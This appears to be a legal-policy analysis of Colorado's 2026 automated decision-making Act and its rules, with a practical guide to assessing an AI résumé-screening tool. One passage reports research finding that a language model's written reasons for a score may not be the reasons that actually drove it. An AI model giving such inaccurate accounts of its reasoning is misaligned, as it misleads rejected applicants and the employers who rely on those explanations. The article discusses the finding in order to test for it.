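Colorado's 2026 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's duties on notices and opt-outs. It drops the 2024 Act's impact assessment, risk management program and duty of reasonable care. A deployer must instead tell people that it uses an automated tool, explain decisions that go against them, let them correct wrong data and, in many cases, have a person review the decision. The Act does not require anyone to compare outcomes between groups.

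On 11 August 2026, Attorney General Phil Weiser's office filed draft rules detailing these duties. It issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. The court order suspending enforcement gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. If that period runs from the adoption date, the deadline is 17 December. The text changed between drafts, so details from the August or October version need checking against the adopted rules.

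### Which tools and decisions the Act covers

The Act applies to "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and produces an output that materially influences a consequential decision. The decision must concern education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The Act leaves out legal services, which the 2024 Act had covered. It also limits employment to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a tool that ranks freelancers is probably outside the Act. Advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention do not count as consequential decisions.

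The Act applies to companies of any size, so a firm with thirty employees must give the same notices as one with 30,000. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also applies to nonprofits. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, however old the tool is. It probably also protects a Texan who applies for a job in Denver, because its definition of "consumer" includes anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado.

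Insurers subject to the state's insurance law on algorithms automatically comply with the Act in their insurance business, but not in hiring. Health organizations covered by HIPAA are mostly exempt, again except in hiring. A lender can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law if that notice contains what the Act requires.

### What a deployer owes the people it makes decisions about

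Suppose the employer in the hiring example uses the software to rank its 1,000 applicants on 20 January 2027, and the recruiter never opens the application ranked 400th. The employer must have given clear notice of the software before using it, and can do so with a prominent statement on the page where people apply.

The employer then has until 19 February, 30 days after the decision, to send this applicant an explanation. Under the statute, the explanation must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it, state the applicant's rights, and provide a simple way to ask for more information. On request, the employer must name the software, its version and its developer, and give the types, categories and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied that information. The employer would owe such an explanation to each of the about 950 people whose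 applications nobody read.

The duty covers more than refusals. An "adverse outcome" also includes much worse terms that are likely to limit someone's access to the opportunity. For example, a landlord that accepts a tenant but demands an unusually high deposit because of a score may owe an explanation.

The applicant can correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but the Act does not require the employer to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can also ask for human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after the decision, in this case until 20 January 2030. The Act suggests keeping version numbers, logs of changes and documentation of important fixes.

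### Chatbots, summaries and repurposed models

The Act exempts a general-purpose chatbot only if its use policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and no "person" markets or configures it for them. On a natural reading, "person" includes the customer, so an employer that configures a chatbot to question and score job applicants cannot rely on the model maker's policy to claim the exemption.

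To qualify, a model maker has to forbid a use that hiring vendors would pay for. It could probably serve both markets with separate terms for its public chatbot and the service it sells to software companies.

A company that uses a language model can easily lose the exemption for summarizing tools, because the exemption does not cover a system that also produces a score or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would define an inference to include any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion. A summary stating that an applicant has held five jobs in six years reports a fact. If the model adds that the applicant seems unreliable, it has made an inference, and the employer can hardly argue that the tool only summarized. But a summary that omits the applicant's best qualification could do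 just as much damage without containing an inference.

The Act does not cover the model maker in the hiring example as long as it does not actually know that the vendor uses its model for hiring, even if it could easily have guessed. The vendor can bring the model maker under the Act by naming hiring as the purpose in their contract, because the definition of developer includes the maker of a component "contracted" for use in a covered tool. A model maker may therefore refuse to sign such a contract.

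A company that counts as a developer must give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, a description of the categories of training data as far as it knows them, and the system's known limitations and risks. It must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and any other information deployers reasonably need to write their explanations. If it withholds something, it must tell the deployer. The 2024 Act would have required developers to describe how they had evaluated the system, but the 2026 Act does not mention evaluation.

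A repurposed tool can have no developer under the Act. Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot that answers questions about shifts, and an employer alters it to score applicants. The vendor is not a developer of the altered tool, because an unaffiliated company changed its intended use. That change would ordinarily make the employer a developer, but the Act excludes companies that build tools for their own internal use. Nobody owes the employer documentation, so it must work out on its own how to explain a rejection. If it offered the tool to other employers, it would lose the exclusion and owe them documentation.

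### When an output "materially influences" a decision

Under the statute, an output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter). The Colorado Department of Law's August draft proposed two definitions of "de minimis" and asked the public to choose between them. Seyfarth called this choice the most important unresolved issue in the draft.

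Standard 1 used "de minimis" in its ordinary sense. A factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it could be more than de minimis even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", and it might not be substantial if independent information played a significantly larger role.

Both versions contained the same presumption. The state would presume material influence if an output such as a score concerned the individual, if the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision or used it to screen what to read, and if it was consistent with the outcome. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence. The choice of standard would have affected a recruiter who looks at the scores but also reads the applications:

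| What happened to the applicant | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 35, and nobody opened the application | Covered | Covered |
| Scored 35, and the recruiter saw the score, read everything and found too little experience | Probably covered | Probably not covered, if the recruiter understood the job and had authority to decide |
| Scored 35, but the recruiter recorded a rejection before seeing the score | Not covered | Not covered |
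| Scored 90, but the recruiter rejected the application after reading it | No presumption | No presumption |

According to Crenshaw, the October draft adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. It let employers rebut the presumption by showing that they had consistently applied a fixed cutoff, had independently reviewed substantial information, or had other evidence from the time of the decision.

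Standard 2 is hard to reconcile with the statute, which sets the threshold at anything more than de minimis. A factor can meet that threshold and still fall well short of "substantial". The 2024 Act also used the term "substantial factor", but defined it to include any output that assisted in a decision and was capable of altering it. The score of 35 in the second row would have met that definition.

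The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, presumes that the tool influenced the decision if it produces a score or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree with the output. Staney's account does not include the condition that the output match the outcome. If the attorney general dropped that condition, the presumption also applies to the applicant who scored 90 and was turned down.

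Employers may respond by hiding the scores until the recruiter has written down an assessment. This would be good evidence of independent judgment, but it would also lose most of the time saved by ranking 1,000 applications.

### The duty on midstream developers

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, created a role that is not in the statute, the "midstream developer." This is a company that builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies the result to another company. If that customer configures the product further before using it, the midstream developer must reasonably obtain the upstream developer's documentation and pass it on.

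The draft's example is a company that builds an application on third-party large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. The company must obtain the model makers' documentation "to the extent possible" and make it available to customers if it markets or licenses the application for consequential decisions. The hiring vendor closely matches this example because the employer adds its own job descriptions.

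The duty may still give the employer little information. It applies only to documentation that a developer has created under the Act, and a model maker that does not count as a developer has no reason to create any. The vendor could then comply by requesting documentation, even if it received none. Model makers often publish documents describing their models, but the draft did not clearly require the vendor to pass those on. The rule would help more if the model maker advertised its model for use in hiring, because it would then have to provide its own documentation.

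The draft also cited the wrong section of the statute for this documentation, apparently by accident. It cited the section on deployers' notices to consumers instead of the one on developers' duties.

The Colorado Department of Law asked about a different arrangement, in which a vendor runs the tool and sends the employer only the results. For example, a staffing agency might rank candidates with its own software and send the employer ten names. The employer makes the hiring decision without ever having seen the tool, and the applicants may have dealt only with the agency. The department asked whether the vendor or the employer should send the explanations, and whether vendors should have to help, as processors do under the Colorado Privacy Act.

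### How specific an explanation must be

The statute requires a description of the decision and of the tool's role in it, but does not mention reasons. The August draft added them. An explanation would have to state the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity", and also cover:

- the roles of the tool and of any human reviewer
- any inference behind the outcome, and the personal data it came from
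- any score behind the outcome, including the score itself
- any fact that led to automatic rejection
- any missing information that the company would have needed

The draft's examples show that companies need to give only modest detail. Citing "internal standards or policies" is too vague, but naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment is enough. In an employment example, a company tells a software developer that she was not promoted because of six years of performance scores and a technical assessment, but it does not have to say how much each counted.

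Under this draft, the employer could tell the applicant ranked 400th that software scored the application 62 out of 100, that a recruiter read only the fifty highest-scoring applications, and that the main reasons for the score were a lack of warehouse experience and a gap in employment.

A company could argue that the attorney general had no power to add a duty to give reasons, especially since the 2024 Act contained such a duty and the legislature left it out of the replacement. The state could reasonably answer that the legislature told the attorney general to clarify the content of these explanations and said that consumers should receive "meaningful and understandable information". It would be hard to describe a tool's role in a rejection meaningfully without giving any reason for the rejection.

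### Whether a language model's stated reasons are good enough

A language model can easily produce reasons as detailed as those in the draft's examples, but the reasons it writes next to a score may not be the real ones, as Karvonen and Marks found. The August draft required the explanation to describe the principal reasons accurately, and provided that a deployer unable to do so "does not comply".

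An employer could check the model's reasons before putting them in a rejection letter by changing facts in the résumé and scoring it again. Suppose the cutoff for the top fifty was 81, and the model wrote that an applicant scored 62 because she had no forklift certificate. Adding a certificate to a copy of her résumé raises the score only to 64. Filling a 14-month employment gap, which the model did not mention, raises it to 83. The gap is then a much better candidate for the principal reason, and a letter citing the missing certificate would have been wrong.

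The employer would need to score each version several times, because a two-point change means little if the same résumé's score varies by three points between runs. Checking five facts three times for each of 950 rejected applicants would take 14,250 runs, which software can automate. The method can still miss reasons that depend on a combination of two facts or on writing style.

The reasons would be more reliable if the model extracted facts from each résumé, such as years of experience and licenses held, and a fixed formula turned those facts into a score. The employer could then get the reasons from the formula, though it would still have to check that the model had extracted the facts correctly.

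Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned that, under the August draft, a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. This slightly overstates the problem, since an employer might determine the reasons with its own tests, but few employers have the staff to do so and most will depend on the vendor. Under the draft, developers should include instructions, where appropriate, for working out the primary factors behind an output.

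### Human review after a rejection

The statute requires that meaningful human review be done by a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the available relevant primary evidence, and does not default to the tool's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, limitations and inputs, and the principal factors behind the output.

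The August draft went further by requiring that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer could not use ADMT, so an employer could not use a second language model to check the first. The company would have to confirm a request within 10 days and answer it within 45, with reasons specific to the evidence.

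A company that declined to offer review would have to prove that review was not commercially reasonable, based on factors such as the harm, the cost and the company's size. If 40 of the 950 rejected applicants asked for review and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 20 hours of a trained person's time. A large employer filling a permanent job would struggle to show that this was unreasonable, while a small one hiring for a two-week position might succeed. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and applied this presumption to a tenant whose landlord refused to renew a lease.

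Some reviews could be quick. In one example, a shopper is refused a store credit card, and the reviewer need only confirm that the tool worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. It would be harder to confirm that a language model had worked properly, because a score it produces, such as 62, has no published threshold or formula behind it.

The draft also directed companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A landlord could let a tenant stay for 45 days, but an employer that needs someone next week would probably fill the job. A successful review would then give the applicant little more than a chance at the next vacancy.

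### What business and consumer groups asked for

Business groups mostly wanted the rules to cover fewer tools. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in July that Colorado's threshold for material influence was far lower than California's for ADMT. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* made a similar complaint about the August draft and added that the draft's definitions were broader than Connecticut's and the EU's. Both comparisons are fair, but the breadth comes mainly from the statute. The attorney general may clarify what "materially influence" means but could not simply substitute California's test.

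In October the Chamber welcomed Standard 2 but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because it would apply every time a trained reviewer independently agreed with an accurate tool. The presumption would have that effect. The main argument for it is practical, since only the employer knows how its recruiter reached a decision, and an investigator would otherwise have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

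The Chamber also asked the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion. The exemption is reasonable for a rule that rejects anyone without a nursing license. It should not cover an employer that rejects every applicant a language model scores below 81, because the model still produces the scores even though people set the cutoff.

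Other objections concerned how much deployers must disclose. The October draft required them to name each source of personal data, including any that a vendor or data broker had used, and to give people their scores on request. The Chamber proposed disclosing categories of sources instead, and argued that releasing scores could let people reverse-engineer a model or commit fraud. Tracing data through several brokers could be hard, but the statute lists "sources" separately from "categories", so naming only categories would leave part of the statute without effect. A single applicant would also learn very little about how a model works from their own score.

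The statutory definition requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence and does not default to the output. Crenshaw is wrong to claim that it requires only training and authority. The Chamber could still fairly object to details the draft rules add, such as the reviewer's independence from the original decision-maker.

The Future of Privacy Forum recommended aligning the rules with the Colorado Privacy Act, including its definitions and transparency duties. That would help landlords and others who must comply with both laws.

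The consumer groups supported the rulemaking but thought the drafts too weak. EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay had praised the department in July for using its authority to protect consumers, and in October they called the proposed rules for automated decisions a positive step. But EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Standard 2 partly supports this concern. An employer could instruct recruiters to record that they had reviewed each application independently, and an investigator would have trouble proving that they hadn't. The reported need for evidence of how much time the recruiter had would make such records easier to challenge, for example if a recruiter had only an afternoon to review 1,000 applications.

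Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology groups, banking groups and others complained at the October hearing about the short implementation period. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. The rules were adopted on 19 November, which left companies about six weeks before their duties began on 1 January. The attorney general probably could not have postponed those duties, because the legislature had set the date. His office instead said in a letter accompanying the October draft that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. As the Chamber pointed out, that statement does not bind later decisions, and Weiser's successor, Jena Griswold, will make them.

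### Enforcement and shared liability

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties. An applicant who never receives an explanation can complain to the state but cannot sue under the Act. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the office must send a notice and allow 60 days to cure it before taking enforcement action. A company that knowingly or repeatedly violates the Act has no right to that period, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

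The cure period works better for some violations than for others. An employer that forgot to post a notice can post one within 60 days, but an applicant who should have had a human review in February gains little from one in September, after the employer has hired someone else.

The state may bring few cases at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered.

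People can still bring separate discrimination claims under existing law. The 2026 Act provides that both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws for a decision that a covered tool materially influenced, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. If a court awarded rejected applicants $200,000 and found the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, their shares would be $120,000 and $80,000. The vendor would be liable only if the employer used the software in a way that the vendor intended, marketed, configured or agreed to. The Act assigns no share of fault to a model maker that does not count as a developer.

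Companies cannot change this division by contract. The Act voids clauses that require one company to cover the other's share of liability for discrimination. A vendor could not, for example, make the employer pay the vendor's $80,000. The Act makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties if the customer used the tool for a purpose the developer had not intended or agreed to. Both companies may still buy insurance.

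This settles the argument over liability that divided Colorado's legislators in 2025, but only in general terms. A court would still have to decide how much of a biased ranking came from the vendor's instructions and how much from the employer's job description.

### Why companies may still test and keep records

An employer that wants a court to assign most of the fault to its vendor will need evidence, and it would help to show that it tested the software before using it, asked the vendor about bias and corrected any problems it found. An employer that did none of this would find it hard to make that case. Employers can no longer rely on a vendor's promise to cover their losses, but under the Act they can still use the contract to obtain test results, notice of model changes or help with explanations.

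The duties to consumers also create work that resembles testing. An employer can confirm that its stated reasons are accurate only by examining how changes to a résumé affect the score, and it can rebut the presumption of material influence only with records of what the recruiter did. But these checks concern individual decisions, so an employer could pass all of them without comparing how many men and women reached the top fifty.

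Vendors have a weaker incentive to test, and the law partly discourages it, because a developer must disclose *known* limitations and risks and a vendor that does not test has fewer to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law asked whether the rules should require developers to share test results or to state that they had done no testing. The department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists testing among the subjects of the proposed rule on developers' disclosures, but the August text of that rule did not require developers to disclose any testing. Requiring vendors to admit that they had done no testing would cost them almost nothing, and employers would be told before they bought the software.

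The Colorado Privacy Act requires landlords it covers to do a yearly fairness evaluation, and they can use the results if a tenant sues. Employers in Colorado have to decide for themselves whether to do a similar evaluation.

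## How a company using a general-purpose model can prepare an assessment now

An employer that hires in both California and Colorado can keep one assessment file for its ranking software. California requires the assessment, and Colorado requires many of the records that go into it. Neither state prescribes a form for the file, and several of the steps below go beyond what either clearly requires.

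Suppose the employer in the hiring example wants to start using the software on 1 March 2027 to fill warehouse jobs in Denver and Fresno. The employer should finish the file before then, because California requires a completed assessment before a new activity begins.

### Describing the use and the decision

The file starts with a description of what the software will do at this employer. For example:

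> The employer will use version 4.2 of the vendor's software to score warehouse job applications from 0 to 100. For each vacancy, a recruiter will read the 50 highest-scoring applications and choose about eight people to interview. Nobody will read the other applications unless an applicant asks for a review.

The last sentence matters most, though an employer may want to leave it out, because it shows that a low score ends most applications. That makes the software ADMT in California and means it materially influences decisions in Colorado. An entry stating only that a recruiter makes the final decision, which is true of the eight interviews, would mislead readers about the 950 applications nobody reads.

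The employer should also list the parts of the system: the vendor's product, the underlying model and its version, the vendor's instructions, the job description, any documents the software looks up, and the cutoff. A change to any of these can change who gets an interview. It also helps to name uses the employer has not assessed, such as setting pay, so a manager who wants to try one knows to ask first.

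### Deciding which laws apply

The employer's revenue is above California's threshold, so it needs a risk assessment there. Colorado requires no assessment for hiring, but the employer must still meet the 2026 Act's requirements for notices, explanations and records.

Both states require employers to give notice before using the software, but the timing and content differ. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's notice must reach people no later than when the business collects their information. It must list the categories of information that affect the output, explain the human's role, and state that the business may not retaliate against people who use their rights. If people can opt out, it must also describe the alternative process. Colorado accepts a simpler public notice near the point of interaction. One notice on the first page of the application form could probably satisfy both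 states if it includes California's content and Colorado's instructions for getting more information. A notice in the confirmation email would be too late for California.

If the software also uses a report from a background-check company, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer uses such a tool to select 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer can rely on the federal notices it sends to the other 77 if it adds information about the tool and the applicants' rights in Colorado.

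The employer should record which version of Colorado's rules it followed, because Staney reported on 3 December that the rules adopted in November were not yet final. It should not rely on the court order suspending enforcement, which may protect only xAI.

### What model makers publish

Large model makers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and test results, when they release a major model. In 2025, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models included results from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that does well on BBQ avoids stereotypes in short questions like this, but that is weak evidence about hiring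 because the test does not involve scoring résumés.

Usage policies may matter more than test results. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing and credit, without human review. Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, finance and housing. Anthropic's September 2025 policy listed résumé screening as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review the output before a decision became final, but it applied that requirement only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. These companies revise their policies, so the employer should save a dated copy of the version in force when it starts.

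Leaving 950 applications unread may violate policies like these. If a low score alone keeps an application from the recruiter, the system is arguably making high-stakes decisions without human review. The vendor could lose access to the model, and the employer could lose its software in the middle of hiring. The employer should describe its process to the vendor and get written confirmation that the model maker's terms allow it.

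The same policies affect whether a chatbot qualifies for Colorado's exemption for general-purpose chatbots, which requires a policy against use in consequential decisions. A policy that allows such use with human review arguably does not meet that requirement. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users came closer to meeting it, because they prohibited using output about a person to make employment, credit or housing decisions. A recruiter who used a personal ChatGPT account to screen résumés would have violated those terms.

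Model makers commonly promise in their contracts with business customers that, by default, they will not train their models on the customer's data. The employer should check that this promise covers data sent through the vendor. It should also find out how long the model maker keeps résumés, since the California assessment has to cover who receives the data and how long the employer keeps it.

Published documents rarely fill all the gaps. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores model makers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. That edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how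 people used their models after release. An employer may therefore find a great deal about a model's abilities but almost nothing about the résumés in its training data.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that model makers' own reporting on bias was sparse and had declined, while outside researchers covered it more thoroughly. The employer should therefore look for independent tests of the exact model its vendor uses. These tests cannot replace the model maker's account of where its data came from.

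### Asking the vendor about the gaps

The employer can now ask the vendor, in writing, for what it still needs to know:

- which model the software uses, and whether the vendor can keep it on a fixed version
- what text the vendor adds to each application before sending it to the model
- whether the software looks up anything about applicants on the web or in other databases
- what data the vendor used to tune the model, if any
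- which bias tests the vendor ran, on which version, and with what results
- which other companies receive applicants' data, and how long they keep it

The vendor will often not know the answer. The employer should record this and what it did in response. For example, the employer might note that the vendor replied on 20 January that the model maker does not disclose its training data, and that the employer therefore tested the software for bias by name and age. No law expressly requires a log of questions, but one would help show California's regulator that the employer looked for limitations in the software's logic.

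The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gave employers some help with vendors that refuse to answer questions. A vendor that withheld information required by the Act would have to cite its legal authority for doing so. If it claimed a trade secret, it would still have to meet the Act's requirements without revealing the secret. The draft also advised vendors to explain how to monitor a tool, including, where appropriate, by collecting and analyzing aggregate data. For a hiring tool, that could mean comparing scores across groups, although the draft did not mention this.

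Answering the question about other companies could also help an employer respond to applicants' data requests. Crenshaw describes a provision in the October draft that applies when an applicant requests personal data that the employer does not hold. The employer would have 15 days to list every third party that holds the data, what each one has, and how to exercise rights with each. The draft also presumed that an employer knows the sources of any information its vendor uses. An employer that maps the data before March could meet the 15-day deadline if the final rules keep these provisions.

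### Testing the system as configured

Before testing, the employer needs to record the system's configuration and then keep it unchanged during the tests, because a result is useful only if the employer can later show which version produced it. It should test the whole system with its own job descriptions and past applications, compare selection rates between groups, and score the same résumés under different names.

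Small changes in wording can affect how a language model rates applicants. Suppose a hiring manager adds to the job description that applicants should fit in with a "young, energetic team". The phrase is a discrimination risk in any job posting, and a model might also use it to mark down people with thirty years of experience. The employer should give the instructions and job description template version numbers, name the people who may edit them, and decide in advance which edits require a new test. An edit that adds a preferred personality requires one, while an edit that corrects a start time probably does not.

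If the software retrieves documents, the employer should save a copy of what it retrieved for each applicant. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct the score after a web page changes. Saved copies would also matter under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft. If an employer obtained information from someone other than the applicant and had no documents to support it, the applicant's own statement would be enough to establish that it was wrong. An employer with no clear need for web searches should ask the vendor to turn them off.

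A language model may also give the same résumé different scores on different runs, sometimes even when the vendor sets its randomness to zero. Suppose the employer scores each of 100 résumés ten times and finds that the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. Two applicants have long-run averages of 82 and 79. If the variation follows a normal curve and the runs are independent, a single run will put the weaker one ahead about 24% of the time:

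standard deviation of the difference = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, and 3 ÷ 4.24 ≈ 0.71

Averaging five runs for each applicant reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.9 points and the chance of a reversal to about 6%, but requires 5,000 runs per vacancy instead of 1,000. Alternatively, the recruiter could read every application within a few points of the cutoff. Averaging does not reduce bias, because a model that takes four points off one group's scores will do so in every run.

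The employer should also have the recruiter read a random sample of the applications that the software would exclude, without seeing the scores. If 5 of 50 are as good as those the recruiter would normally interview, about 95 of the 950 excluded applicants may be that good. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 200, but even 40 should worry an employer that plans to interview eight people. No law expressly requires this check, though it would help the employer show that it qualifies for California's hiring exception to the opt-out.

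Once the software is in use, the employer should keep a record for each applicant of:

- the date and the versions of the software, model and instructions
- the application and anything else the software processed
- the score and the model's stated reasons
- what the recruiter did

Colorado's August and October drafts treated scores and inputs as personal data that a rejected applicant may request. These individual records contain sensitive material, so the employer should eventually delete them, but it must keep them until the retention periods in both states have ended.

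### Setting up human review

The company needs separate records of the recruiter's review of the top fifty applications. According to Staney, Colorado's adopted rules include an example in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The state presumes that the scores influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without such a review cannot rebut the presumption.

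Under the adopted rules, evidence of independent judgment includes independent analysis of substantial information, enough time to do it, authority, knowledge of the subject, and decisions that went against the tool's output. Written records of that judgment would be most useful for the 42 applicants in each round whose applications the recruiter reads but who don't get an interview. The recruiter should write a sentence or two about each one, and the employer should track how often the recruiter departs from the ranking. If the recruiter picked the eight highest scores for twenty vacancies in a row, a claim of independent judgment would be hard to believe. But nobody should reject a strong applicant just to create a record of disagreement.

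This work needs to be part of someone's job, with time set aside for it. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said managing them had become a meaningful part of their work, but only 24% said this appeared in their job description or performance goals. The survey covers workers generally, not recruiters specifically. An employer can easily avoid the problem by adding the review to the recruiter's duties and setting a realistic number of applications to review per day.

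The employer also needs someone to review rejections when applicants in Colorado ask. The adopted rules, as Staney describes them, keep the August draft's deadlines for this review and its ban on help from AI. The Colorado Department of Law's draft would also have required a record of each review with:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the evidence available, including anything the applicant sent
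- the reviewer's access to information about the tool's use, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output, with a written justification

This list makes a good form even if the final rules differ. The draft also barred senior managers from steering reviewers and required that reviewers be protected from retaliation, so the employer should not choose a reviewer who reports to the manager who bought the software.

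Under the August draft, when an applicant corrects a fact and asks for reconsideration, the employer must repeat the decision with the right data. This raises a problem particular to language models, because the vendor may have changed models since the first decision. If so, the employer cannot fairly compare, say, a new score of 78 with an old cutoff of 81. The safest approach is for a person to read the corrected application.

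### Recording the decision to go ahead

The employer now has to decide whether to use the software, and a useful entry gives reasons and conditions. For example:

> The software is approved for warehouse jobs only, from 1 March 2027. It is expected to save 45 hours of recruiter time per vacancy. The main risk is unfair rejection of qualified applicants, particularly those with gaps in employment. The first test found that the software penalized such gaps, so the vendor changed the instructions and the employer tested again. Approval requires the recruiter to read all applications within six points of the cutoff and the employer to repeat the bias tests every three months. If the employer cannot explain a difference between groups within 30 days, it will stop using the software.

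Neither state requires such conditions, but they make it easier to show that someone weighed the risks and had the power to refuse. The head of hiring, who has authority over the software, could sign the entry.

The employer should ask a lawyer about privilege before it writes down test results, but it should still include known problems in the assessment. An assessment that omits a harm the employer had already measured would be more damaging evidence than the test itself.

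### When to reopen the file

A yearly review is sensible, although California requires one only every three years. Some events should reopen the file immediately:

- a new version of the model or the vendor's product
- a change to the instructions, the cutoff or the documents the software can retrieve
- a new use, such as screening for office jobs, or hiring in another state
- a test result outside the limits the employer has set
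- a complaint, correction or human review that reveals a fault in the tool
- a change in the law or in the model maker's usage policy

Model changes are the hardest of these to catch. Colorado law lets a developer give notice of a material update "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change. The developer can also rely on public release notes if it alerts each customer to them. A model maker that does not count as a developer doesn't have to give notice, so the vendor may have no notice to pass on.

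The employer should therefore ask for a contract that keeps the software on a fixed model version and requires notice before any change. It can also check for unannounced changes by scoring the same 50 fictional résumés every week. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is about 0.4 for the average of 50 scores and about 0.6 for the difference between two weeks' averages. Chance alone would then produce a shift of at least two points about once in a thousand checks, so the employer should ask the vendor about any shift that large. It should also compare groups within the 50, because one group's scores could rise while another's fell, leaving the average unchanged.

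Model makers retire old versions, so an employer can't rely on a fixed version indefinitely. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If notice came on 1 June, the old model could be retired on 31 July. If the vendor needed three weeks to adapt its product, the employer would have a little over five weeks to test the new version. The employer should score the same past applications with both models and check who moves into or out of the top fifty, because the same cutoff may select different applicants.

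If the tests are not finished in time, the employer can have people read the applications until the tests are done. If it switches models anyway and the new one is worse for applicants, California requires it to update the assessment within 45 days, but some applicants may already have lost interviews.

### If an agent does the screening

The company should also revisit its assessment if it replaces the ranking software with an AI agent. An agent might read an application, search the web, email the applicant a question, score the result and schedule an interview. The 2026 Act does not treat routine scheduling or administrative routing as a consequential decision unless it materially influences someone's access to the job. However, one of the early steps could have that influence. If the agent sends follow-up questions only to applicants it rates as promising, the others have less complete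 applications when it scores them. The Colorado General Assembly included "constraining" a decision among the ways an output can affect its outcome, which probably covers this.

Errors also build up over several steps. If an agent completes each of five steps correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all five right for about 90% of applicants (0.98⁵). In a pool of 1,000, about 96 would experience at least one error. Testing the final score on clean data would miss errors in earlier steps, such as sending a question to the wrong address or using a web page about someone with the same name.

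A reasonable record for an agent would list each step it may take, the accounts and data it can use, and the points where it must wait for a person. It would also log what the agent did for each applicant and name an employee who can stop the agent. The employer should test the whole sequence, using cases that include incomplete applications and common names. It should not let the agent send rejections by itself, because of the usage policies and because nobody could catch an error before the applicant received it.

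An employer's staff may have access to AI agents that the employer never chose for hiring. Staney reports that on 1 December 2026 OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for enterprise customers and described them as able to "take on ongoing responsibilities". A recruiter could ask one of these agents to pick the best ten applicants from a folder. That would start a new use of ADMT without an assessment or a notice, so the employer should check which agents its staff can use and restrict those agents' access to job applications.

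### How the file fits the laws and the NIST framework

In the table, "required" means that the text contains the duty, "inferred" means that an employer would struggle to comply without the item, and "optional" means that no provision requires it. Because the privacy laws mostly exclude job applicants, their column shows what would apply if a landlord covered by those laws used similar software to score tenants. Everything in the NIST framework is voluntary.

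| Part of the file | California risk assessment | Privacy-law assessments of profiling | Colorado's 2026 Act | NIST function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, decision and data | Required | Required in detail in Colorado and Connecticut | Inferred, for notices and explanations | Map |
| Vendor's and model maker's documents | Inferred | Required in Colorado for evaluations of bought software | Vendor must supply its own; inferred for the employer | Govern, Map |
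| Log of unanswered questions | Inferred, to describe limitations | Inferred in Colorado | Optional | Map |
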